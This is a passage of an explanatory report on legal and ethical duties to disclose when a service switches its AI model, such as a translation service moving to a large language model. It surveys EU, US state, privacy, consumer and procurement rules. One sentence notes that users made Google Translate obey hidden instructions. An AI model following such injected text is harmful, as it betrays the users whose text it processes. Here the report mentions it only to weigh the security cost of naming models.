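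The annex is less useful for predicting how well the service will work. A supplier can describe a model's limitations in general terms but have no figures for discharge instructions in Haitian Creole, so the provider would still have to run its own tests.

Suppliers must also keep the information up to date after the provider has chosen a model. Suppliers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models make the same commitment (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by ETO AGORA). If the supplier replaces Model G with a newer version under the same name, it should update the documentation too. But the duty is to make the information available, which may not include alerting the provider, so a careful provider would ask for advance notice in its contract.

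### Whether the information has to travel further

Article 53 doesn't require the translation company to pass the supplier's documentation on to the clinics or their patients, and it gives neither group a right to it. Consumer and data protection law may require the company to tell them some of the same things, but for other reasons.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model normally remains the provider of a system only. According to *General-purpose AI models*, an overview by the law firm CMS, it becomes the provider of a model only if it substantially modifies the original. In separate guidelines from 2025, the Commission suggested treating the company as a model provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

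The invented company rents its model without retraining it, so it is well below the threshold. Cursor probably exceeded it. Cursor says its own training made up three quarters of the computing effort behind Composer 2, which is three times Kimi's share and nine times the threshold. If that figure is right and Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor probably became a model provider with its own duties for the part it added.

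One of those duties, which requires model providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, would have mattered to its users. The Commission's template for this summary has a field for any earlier model that the new one modifies, so a properly completed summary would have named Kimi. Few other parts of EU transparency law require a company to tell the public which model it started from. However, the duty applies to companies that do a lot of further training, not to those that rent a model and put their own name on the product.

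### Substantial changes to high-risk systems

The Act deals with changes most directly in its rules on high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products that need assessment by an independent organization called a notified body, including many medical devices. General translation isn't on the list of sensitive uses. The clinic version of the invented service would be high-risk in the EU if it counted as a medical device and needed this assessment.

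Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have it assessed against the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, cybersecurity, training data quality and human oversight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

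After a switch to an LLM, the device's purpose would still be to translate discharge instructions. But the switch would probably affect compliance, both because the provider would know much less about the training data and because of the new risks, which would probably also require a new 510(k) in the United States. Fewer mistranslations wouldn't remove the need for a new assessment, because the definition covers changes that affect compliance even if they improve the system.

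The information would also reach deployers, one step further than under Article 53. Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and any changes planned at the first assessment. After the switch, the old instructions would be wrong about accuracy and known risks, so the provider would have to revise them. A clinic that read the revised instructions would probably notice that something had changed, but patients would still depend on the clinic to tell them.

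To write those instructions, the provider would need more from its model supplier than Annex XII guarantees. Under Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced fines for breaching this duty.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

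The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The table shows when the parts most relevant to a backend switch begin to apply.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Suppliers of new general-purpose models must document them; those with older models have until August 2027 | The provider can ask its supplier for the Annex XII information |
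| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including the duty to say that a system is AI | None for plain translation; a notice if the provider adds a chat feature |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking, for generative systems already on the market in August | None for translations; marks on any summaries |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | None unless the provider offers the service for a listed use |
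| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | A new assessment if the clinic version is a medical device and the provider replaces its model |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Could affect a clinic version intended for public hospitals |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply don't have to comply unless their designs later change significantly, in which case all the high-risk duties apply, including the assessment. The European Parliament and Council explain that the provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

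Suppose the provider of the clinic version puts it on the European market in 2027 with the old model. The provider could keep selling that version after August 2028 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Installing the LLM in 2029 would probably end this exemption, but installing it in July 2028 would not. This gives companies a reason to switch early, perhaps before they have tested the new model properly, or to keep an old model that makes more mistakes. The rules for medical devices would still apply in both cases, so the provider couldn't skip outside review.

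### US state laws

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 50, but several states have passed narrower laws. The table describes these laws as enacted in 2024 and 2025. Legislatures amend them often, so a provider should check the current text before relying on them.

| Law | Trigger | What the company must disclose | Does replacing one AI model with another trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
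| Utah, generative AI (2024, amended 2025) | A consumer clearly asks; or a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses AI in a high-risk interaction | That the person is dealing with AI | No |
| Maine, chatbots in trade (2025) | A reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a human | That the consumer isn't dealing with a human | No |
| California, companion chatbots (2025) | A reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; stricter rules for known minors | That the chatbot is artificial, with regular reminders for minors | No |
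| California, patient messages (2024) | A clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | Not by itself, but it can bring a clinic's messages under the law |
| California, training data (2024) | A developer offers the public a generative AI system or a substantially modified one | A summary of the training data | Yes, if the change is material |
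| Colorado, high-risk AI (2024) | A consumer interacts with AI; or a company uses AI in important decisions, such as hiring | That the consumer is dealing with AI; further information about the decisions | For high-risk systems, if it creates a new risk of discrimination |

Utah's and Maine's laws and California's companion chatbot law have much the same purpose as Article 50(1). They protect people who might think they are talking to a human. A company that replaces one chatbot model with another can leave its notice as it is. None of the three laws is likely to apply to the translation box, because its users don't mistake it for a person.

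California's law on patient messages, AB 3030, matters more for the invented service. It applies to clinics and other health facilities that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. A written message must begin with a statement that generative AI produced it and tell the patient how to contact a human. Discharge instructions are clearly about the patient's health. It is less clear whether translating a doctor's words counts as generating a message, but a cautious clinic would assume that it might.

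Suppose a Californian clinic decided years ago that its translation software wasn't generative AI. That may have been reasonable for a task-specific model, though the law defines the term broadly and the old model also produced text. The clinic's position becomes much harder to defend after the software switches to an LLM. The clinic has the duty to inform patients, but only the software provider knows about the switch. If the provider stays silent, it could cause the clinic to break the law unknowingly.

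The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. If the bilingual nurse checks every translated sheet, the clinic doesn't need the statement, whichever model produced the translation. The exemption doesn't depend on how well the nurse checks, so it would apply even if the nurse missed an instruction the model had invented.

### State laws that do respond to a change

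California's training data law, AB 2013, comes closest to a general rule about switches. A developer must post a summary of the training data before it first offers a generative AI system to the public and again before it offers a substantial modification. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. Replacing a translation model with an LLM that makes 60% fewer serious mistranslations would seem to qualify.

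The law may not apply to the translation company. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for the public. The company could argue that its supplier developed the AI and it only rents access, but the company does produce a service for the public and has changed what that service does. If the law does apply, the company would have to describe training data it has never seen. The practical solution would be to link to the supplier's summary, which would reveal whose model the company uses.

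Even then, users would learn about the change only if they looked, because the developer posts the summary on its website and doesn't have to tell anyone it's there. The summary describes the datasets, including whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, but not the system's mistakes. It would be little help to a clinic worried about invented instructions.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. This is useful to a translation company choosing a supplier, but the law gives that company's users no right to know that it has chosen one.

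Colorado's 2024 act went further for high-risk systems. It required developers to update a public statement about their systems within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, and it required companies using such systems to assess their effects again. The act counted a modification as substantial only if it created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, so switching to a model that invented medical instructions might not have qualified if it did so equally for all groups of users. The state postponed the act to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore good evidence that a legislature can require companies to act when a system changes, but it may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

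Federal policy makes the future of all these laws less certain. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for federal legislation that would override many of them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. A provider with users in California or Utah must still follow that state's law unless Congress, a valid federal rule or a court has displaced it.

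## Duties to announce changes in consumer, data protection and procurement rules

Several general rules come closer than AI transparency law to requiring a company to announce a backend switch, because they apply when a service or its suppliers change, whether or not AI is involved. But each rule protects a particular group, so a provider may owe a detailed notice to a government buyer, a short one to a subscriber and none to a patient.

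### Changes to a consumer's service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts in which companies supply digital content or services to consumers. Under Article 19, a company that supplies a service over a period of time can freely make changes that keep the service in line with the contract, such as fixing a bug. It can go further only on these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
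- The consumer doesn't pay extra for it.
- The company informs the consumer of the change "in a clear and comprehensible manner".
- If the change has more than a minor negative effect on the consumer's access to the service or use of it, the company also gives notice "reasonably in advance", in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. This notice must cover the features and timing of the change and the consumer's right to end the contract.

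Replacing a working translation model with an LLM does more than keep the service in line with its contract, so the conditions in Article 19 would apply. The company has to inform consumers even if the change only improves the service, so Article 19 is probably the closest EU law comes to a general duty to announce a backend switch.

The company doesn't have to name the model or its supplier, and it doesn't have to give advance notice if the change does no harm. "We have improved our service" is probably too vague, since a reader couldn't tell whether the company had corrected a few words or replaced the whole model. "We now translate your text with a large language model" seems enough, although it doesn't mention the new kinds of error.

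A company can't avoid the duty to announce changes by writing into its terms of use that it may make them without notice. Under Article 22 of the EU rules, consumers aren't bound by terms that take these rights away in advance.

The Directive covers users of a translation website only if they are consumers who either pay or provide personal data that the company uses for more than running the service and meeting its legal duties. A free account would count if the company used its data for advertising, but a visitor who pastes in one sentence without an account might not. Clinics aren't consumers, so Article 19 doesn't protect them unless their country has extended it to businesses. Their patients have no contract with the provider.

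### Whether a better average can count as a negative effect

A switch to an LLM can leave some customers worse off even when total failures fall, as they do in the invented translation service, from 30 to 21 per 1,000 sentences. The company would probably cite that fall to argue that its switch harms nobody, but Article 19 refers to "the consumer's access to or use of" the service and contains nothing about averages across customers. The WMT25 ratings showed that an LLM can beat a commercial service in Bhojpuri and lose to it in Estonian. After such a switch, a subscriber who translates only into Estonian would be worse off, as would someone with a threatening letter that the new model refused to translate.

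New kinds of error are harder to classify. One of the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, calls for an objective assessment based on the service's purpose and on the quality and features normal for services of its type. This mostly helps the provider, because many translation services now use LLMs and an occasional invented phrase is arguably a normal flaw. A consumer could reply that a translator's purpose is to convey what the original says, and that software that answers a letter instead of translating it doesn't serve that purpose.

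How often the errors occur also matters, because minor effects don't count. Someone who translates 20 sentences a month would get about two of the new failures a year, while serious mistranslations would fall from about seven to three. A court would be unlikely to find more than minor harm in that. Someone who translates 500 sentences a month from official letters would get more than 50 of the new failures a year. That person might have a better case, especially if they had learnt to spot the old errors and couldn't spot the new ones.

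For most consumers, then, a better average probably settles the matter. The FDA's test for medical devices leads to a different answer because it depends on whether a change creates a new risk, whereas Article 19 concerns how well the consumer can use the service after the change.

The provider still has to decide what to do before the switch, when it doesn't know whose language will get worse. It could send everyone the fuller notice, or it could let consumers keep the old version at no extra cost, in which case they have no right to end the contract. An option like Google Translate's Classic mode would qualify, as long as it stayed available and worked properly. Letting paying ChatGPT users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months would only have postponed the question of whether they could end the contract.

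Consumers who have the right to end the contract can do so within 30 days of the change or of receiving the notice, whichever is later. Suppose the translation service switches to a large language model on 2 March. A subscriber who got the email in February has until 1 April to leave free of charge, and one who got it on 16 March has until 15 April. A provider that sends the notice late therefore faces free cancellations for longer. The right is useful to a person who has paid for a year in advance, but it adds very little for users of a free website, who can leave whenever they like.

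### New suppliers under data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a clinic pastes a patient's discharge instructions into the translation service, the clinic is the controller and the translation company is its processor. A model supplier that receives the text becomes a subprocessor.

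Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the controller approves each company individually, the processor must ask before it switches. If the controller has given a general authorisation, the processor must inform it of any intended addition or replacement, so that the controller has a chance to object.

The GDPR sets no notice period and doesn't specify what happens after an objection. Contracts usually cover both, and often let a customer who objects end the contract. In its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, wrote that a processor must actively draw the controller's attention to the change, and that updating a list on a web page isn't enough.

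The European clinics that use the translation service should therefore learn the model supplier's name before the switch. The notice, like the data flow entry in a software bill of materials, would not describe how well the new model translates.

The 2 million other users are in a weaker position. The provider is usually the controller of their data, so under Article 28 the model supplier has duties to the provider and not to them. The provider's privacy notice must cover who receives their data, but it may give only a category, such as "technology suppliers". In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice decided that people who formally request access to their data can generally insist on the recipients' names. A user who suspected a change could make such a request to find out who supplies the model, and a patient with the same suspicion could try this with the clinic.

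The duty to give notice under Article 28 also depends on another company handling the data. If the provider downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, no new company receives any text, so the provider owes no notice, even though the model may produce just as many made-up instructions as a rented one. The list may also stay the same if the provider rents a model from the cloud company that already stores its data.

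Even when a subprocessor notice adds a new name, it may not be the model maker's. Moonshot says Cursor got Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, so a notice would have named Fireworks, and a customer could only have guessed that the model was Kimi.

### Anthropic on Microsoft's list

In 2025, Microsoft began adding Anthropic's models to Copilot, the AI assistant it offers with its office software. *Coming Soon*, itelio's repost of Microsoft's notice to customers, describes the models as optional when they were introduced in September. Customers who wanted them had to turn them on and accept Anthropic's own terms.

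Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought Anthropic's models under Microsoft's terms, and changed the default. According to Microsoft, administrators got a new setting on 8 December 2025, and the models became available by default to most commercial customers on 7 January 2026. Administrators therefore had 30 days to find the setting and turn it off, which meant losing some features.

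Microsoft left Anthropic's models off for customers in the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries. It warned that Anthropic's processing fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within Europe. Berry (2026) notes in *Data Risks* that customers elsewhere may also have rules about where their data can go, and that text sent to Claude goes to Anthropic's data centres even though Microsoft's contractual safeguards cover it.

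Microsoft has a separate setting for Anthropic's models inside Office applications such as PowerPoint, but this one is on by default for European and British organisations that became customers after 25 March 2026. Older customers have to look up their own default. An administrator who had left Anthropic off in January therefore had a second setting to check.

Most of this information went to administrators, but some reached the people who use Copilot. Microsoft promised that its main Copilot app would show on screen when a Claude model was in use, which is more than Article 28 requires. The University of Miami told its users that Anthropic was now a subprocessor and would not train its models on the university's data, and explained how to select Claude. The announcement reads like the launch of a new feature, which is roughly what the change was for the university's staff.

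Business customers also had documents to update. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*, a blog post, warns that a customer's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, is incomplete if it covers Copilot but doesn't mention Anthropic. A clinic that updated its assessment after a similar notice might well then ask whether the new model makes different mistakes.

Microsoft's change is less drastic than most backend switches, because the company added a supplier alongside the existing one and users often select Claude themselves. But it shows that a large provider can name a new model supplier, give a month's warning and offer an opt-out.

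### When silence is misleading

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids companies from misleading consumers through statements or omissions. Under Article 7, an omission is misleading if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made. Such decisions include keeping a service as well as buying it.

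A tourist who wants to read a menu would probably keep using the product whichever model did the translating, so failing to announce the new model is unlikely, by itself, to break the law. Outdated promises carry more legal risk. If the invented company's website still promises to delete text immediately, but the new supplier keeps it for 30 days, the promise is now a false statement about something many people care about. It doesn't help the company that the promise was true when it was written.

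A selective announcement can also mislead. The translation service could accurately claim "60% fewer serious mistranslations", but a reader would naturally conclude that the translations needed less checking. The provider would be much safer if it also mentioned the invented text.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. An omission can also be deceptive, usually because it makes something the company did communicate misleading.

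Complete silence can still be unfair. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver when the fuel cap came off. The Commission didn't consider the company's silence deceptive, but found it unfair because the injuries were severe and an effective warning would have been worth its cost.

Under the current statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. An invented instruction to stop a medicine could injure a patient, who has no reasonable way to avoid it. The 18 fewer mistranslations, which the provider would cite as the benefit, come from the new model, not from failing to disclose it. Whether nine new failures in 1,000 sentences make substantial injury likely is harder to decide, and depends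 on how many of them reach patients and cause harm.

Two enforcement cases from 2025 deal with companies that misdescribed their AI:

- The FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. According to the FTC, the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit it had deployed before September 2022.

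The lesson of the Workado case for providers is that an accuracy figure measured on the old model becomes unsupported on the day they switch, even if the new model is better, because the evidence is about software that customers no longer use. The Presto case is closer to an example of a hidden backend, but the SEC protects investors, and the restaurants and their customers gained no right to be told. Neither case involved a penalty merely for replacing a model without an announcement.

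### Notice clauses in US government contracts

Government buyers can write the duty to announce a change into the contract. In 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-18 on buying AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, the memo directed agencies to require contractors to notify them and get their acceptance before integrating new AI features or components into a service already under contract. That would have let an agency block a backend switch.

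Memorandum M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 in April 2025 and still calls for notice before contractors add new AI features or components. The National Law Review reports that it applies to contracts that follow from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, so many older contracts aren't covered. It also excludes AI embedded in common commercial products with substantial non-AI purposes, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). A translation website would be covered because AI translation is its main purpose. A word processor with a translation button probably wouldn't be, although switching that button to a language model could cause the same errors.

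OMB added rules for LLMs in December 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), a vendor that didn't develop the LLM itself has to disclose any extra controls it uses to modify the model's output. The translation company withheld the wording of its instruction to the model from its software bill of materials, but it would have to tell a federal customer at least that it uses such an instruction.

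The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has the most detailed terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued its new clause as a "class deviation", a policy it can use at once while a formal rule follows. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

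Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a June draft of the GSA clause that exempted LLMs embedded in products such as word processors. The final clause, however, covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause also overrides the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict.

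According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side before it discontinues or replaces a model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A federal clinic could use that time to run its own discharge sheets through both models. This is far more useful than an email, but the clause doesn't guarantee the overlap because it requires only "reasonable efforts" to provide it.

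The contractor must also report certain harmful changes within seven days of identifying them. These changes include material ones that weaken safeguards or make the output less accurate or truthful. The report must explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects the contractor found. Because the seven days start when the contractor discovers the harm, the notice may arrive after the switch.

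The translation service's switch could count as harmful even though performance improves on average, because Will also lists truthfulness, and a model that adds instructions the doctor never wrote is less truthful in that respect. The provider would struggle to claim that it hadn't identified the problem, since it already has the numbers from its test. This rule comes closer than any other in this area to requiring a provider to disclose the new kinds of error themselves.

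GSA's earlier drafts contained a more direct duty. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the June version would have required contractors to give at least 30 days' notice before adding or replacing any LLM, harmful or not. Neither Will nor Zava mentions that duty in describing the final clause, so a contractor should check the clause itself before assuming the duty was dropped.

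The clause may not cover a product's first switch to an LLM. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined an LLM as a generative model that can produce natural-language responses to prompts, which hardly describes a model that only translates. If the final definition is similar, an agency that bought the translation service with its old model would have had no reason to include the clause in its contract. It would have to rely on the kind of notice term M-25-22 calls for, or on a contracting officer who added the clause later.

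If the model supplier withdraws a model, the clause requires the contractor to pass on the supplier's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have informed the government on 7 October, leaving 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the replacement is ready. If the supplier gave only a month's warning, there would be too little time for that evaluation.

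### What the translation service has to tell whom

Suppose the invented service has consumers and clinics in the EU, and one of its 300 business customers is a US federal agency whose contract includes the GSA clause. The table assumes that the provider rents the new model.

| Rule | Who learns of the switch | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2019/770, if the harm is minor or absent | Consumers with a contract | No fixed time | That the service has changed, and roughly how |
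| Directive 2019/770, if the harm is more than minor | Consumers with a contract | Reasonably in advance | The features and date of the change, and their right to leave or keep the old version |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Clinics and other businesses that send personal data | Before the supplier receives the data | The supplier's name, but nothing about errors |
| GDPR, privacy notice and access requests | Other users | When the provider collects their data, or after they ask | A category of recipient; usually the name, if they ask |
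| EU and US deception law | Anyone whom an old promise or a half-truth would mislead | Before it misleads them | Whatever corrects the false impression |
| GSA clause, replacement of an LLM | The federal agency | 30 days before a major replacement, with reasonable efforts | How the new model performs on the agency's own documents |
| GSA clause, harmful change | The federal agency | Within seven days of identifying the harm | The change, its purpose, the tests and the negative effects |
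| None of these rules | Patients | When the clinic chooses | Whatever the clinic passes on |

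## Deciding whether to disclose when no law requires it

The provider of the hypothetical translation service could follow every rule described so far and still tell many of its free users nothing about the new model. It has to decide whether to tell them anyway. Several good arguments favor disclosure, but they differ on who should be told and what they should be told.

### Users check for the errors they know

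One argument starts from how people check a machine's work:

1. People who use a system for a while learn where it goes wrong, and check those places most carefully.
2. A new component goes wrong in different places.
3. Users usually can't see that the component has changed.
4. So unless someone tells them, they will go on checking the wrong places.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of harm with a game. Paid online workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. Workers could reject the advice and do the task themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects the system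 got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. If the more accurate system made mistakes on new kinds of object, workers had to relearn when to trust it, so they did worse than workers whose system never changed. If it made no new kinds of mistake, they did better.

People may also be slow to notice a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an earlier finding that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

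The game is good evidence that an update does harm when it changes which errors the system makes. It is weaker evidence for disclosure, because it compared different updates rather than the same update with and without a notice. Workers told only "we have a new model" would still have had to find the new mistakes themselves, though they might have started looking sooner. This argument therefore supports telling users which errors to look for, while naming the model would add little.

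### Old tests and unwelcome suppliers

Business customers that tested the old component have another reason to want notice. Without it, they will keep relying on test results that no longer apply.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how test results can go out of date. Models from five suppliers decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but the size and form of the bias changed. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap in the amounts given to funded founders shrank from about 30,000 euros to 9,000. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, so an investor who had tested only the amounts would have thought the new model was fairer.

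Other customers may object to a switch even if the product gets better. A law firm may not want its clients' documents to go to another company, and a defence contractor may have to avoid software from certain countries. Cursor used Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. VentureBeat notes that Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which could matter to such a contractor no matter how well the model writes code. But Cursor got Kimi through a hosting company, so the model could process customers' code without Moonshot receiving it.

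This argument assumes that customers are entitled to choose whom they deal with, even for reasons the provider finds unconvincing. It is most persuasive when the product handles confidential text, and much less so when a customer merely prefers another brand of model, since a provider can't cater to every preference. Where the argument works, it requires the provider to name the model's supplier, which isn't necessary when warning users about new errors.

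### Tracing faults

Faults are also easier to trace if people know what changed and when. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a hosted model may start behaving differently because of new model weights, altered safety rules, a change to the supplier's servers or ordinary randomness. In their tests, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be chance, and they couldn't tell which it was without information from the supplier.

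*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital whose software recommends which stroke patients to transfer. An update slightly improves the software's overall accuracy but changes its advice for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient gets worse. The software's maker can show that it stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but nobody can show that the doctor knew about the change. A dated notice would have given the hospital a chance to warn its doctors and given investigators a starting point.

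### Whether the model is the provider's own business

A provider might reply that customers pay for translations and that it need not say how it produces them, just as a bakery need not announce a new oven. This argument is right if the product performs as before and customers can judge it for themselves. A website that uses a new model to suggest films, for example, probably doesn't need to announce it.

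Average performance can hold steady while individual results change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive LLMs at judging whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28% of the judgements that the older GPT-4o Mini had got right. With another set, the figure was 11.5%. The change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 was smaller, and with the first set of instructions Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. A provider that checked only the overall score would not have seen these losses. Even if the new model performed perfectly, a customer could still object that its text now goes to a company it never agreed to deal with.

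### Notices that nobody reads

American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of mandated disclosure, which requires companies to give people information so that they can decide for themselves. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good", and compared disclosures to the endless terms that everybody clicks through. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urged policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what would help.

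Even people with a lot to lose may miss a notice about a change. When a model supplier retires a model, programs that depend on it can stop working, so suppliers announce retirements in advance. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of code changes on GitHub and estimated that developers made 82% of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date. Some of those programs were probably not in active use. But if professionals miss a warning that their own product is about to break, casual users are unlikely to read an email about a translation model closely.

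The same data suggest that better notices can help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the moves came late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only 13% came late. The comparison is imperfect because leaving that API meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged developers to plan. Some developers learnt of a retirement only from an error message, and an email warning doesn't help if it goes to a contractor who set up the account. Kim therefore recommends putting warnings in the responses that the software receives.

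The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. Washing instructions in a shirt are a plausible example, since they are short, appear where people need them, and explain what to do. A notice can also help people who never read it. If one hospital's data protection officer objects to a new supplier, the provider may change its plans for everyone.

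The critics are probably right to object to emailing 2 million people after every update. Their argument is much weaker against a short warning beside the translation, or a log that customers' software reads automatically.

### Attackers, rivals and the price of honesty

Naming a model may help attackers, who can try tricks that already work on it elsewhere. This risk is real but limited, because keeping the name secret protects less than it seems to. Users made Google Translate obey hidden instructions without knowing which Gemini model it ran, and a developer identified Cursor's base model within hours. The provider can warn everyone that hidden text may alter a translation, and give the model's name only to business customers that agree to keep it confidential. This would also keep the name from rivals, though knowing it is unlikely to help them much if anyone can rent the model.

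Another objection is that models change too often for a company to announce each change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek kept one model name, deepseek-chat, for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten releases. A notice about every two months would soon tire casual users, but a log could easily list that many changes. The number would be much higher if it included every edit to a prompt or filter.

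A harder objection to answer is that a company that admits to new errors may lose customers to one that has the same errors and keeps quiet. The limited evidence suggests that this loss may be small. In Kim's data, only 8% of developers moved to another company's model after theirs was retired, and those whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Cursor openly described Composer 2.5 as built on Kimi, and it still ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

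Neither case is much like a translation website, because developers have to do some work to change suppliers, while a translation user can open a rival's page in seconds. A ranking also measures quality, not sales, and Cursor's customers already knew about Kimi. The first translation company to publish its rate of invented text might well lose customers. That risk is a good reason to want a common rule that makes its competitors publish their rates too, but it does little to justify leaving clinics unaware of a danger to patients.

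### Promising results instead

If notices work badly, a provider could instead promise results and remain free to use any model. Its contract might cap the number of failures and give customers a refund if failures exceeded the cap. People who never read notices would benefit without doing anything.

However, choosing what to cap is hard. Suppose the translation service had promised at most 30 serious failures per 1,000 sentences. The new model produces 21, so the provider would keep its promise, even though nine of those failures are of a kind that clinics aren't used to catching. A separate cap on invented text would solve this, but nobody would have thought to include one in a contract for the old model, which produced no invented text in the test. Performance duties therefore depend on some disclosure, because customers need to know what kind of component they are getting in order to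 ask for the right promises.

Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses relying on an LLM set their own limits by writing down what the model must not get wrong, grouping their tests by risk, and rejecting any new version that fails a group. In one of their examples, code that works with a database has to pass more than 95% of its tests, and no code may contain a security violation. They tested this approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Results for database and login code stayed fairly stable, but results for tasks that required a strict data format changed more, which an overall score could have hidden. They acknowledge that tight limits cause false alarms and loose ones let real problems through.

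This method would help the translation company judge its supplier's updates. It would help a clinic less, because the clinic can't refuse a new version of a website unless the provider keeps the old one running, and it doesn't know when to test unless someone announces the change.

Developers can also train a new model to avoid mistakes that the old one didn't make. Bansal and colleagues did this up to a point without losing much accuracy. A provider that rents its model usually can't train it this way. Promises about performance also don't help a customer that objects to the model's supplier.

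### Who has proposed what

Several researchers proposed new duties in 2026, mostly for model suppliers and not for the companies that build products on their models. Abraham and Bucknall have the most complete scheme, with a different duty for each kind of change:

- A large shift in what the model can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation.
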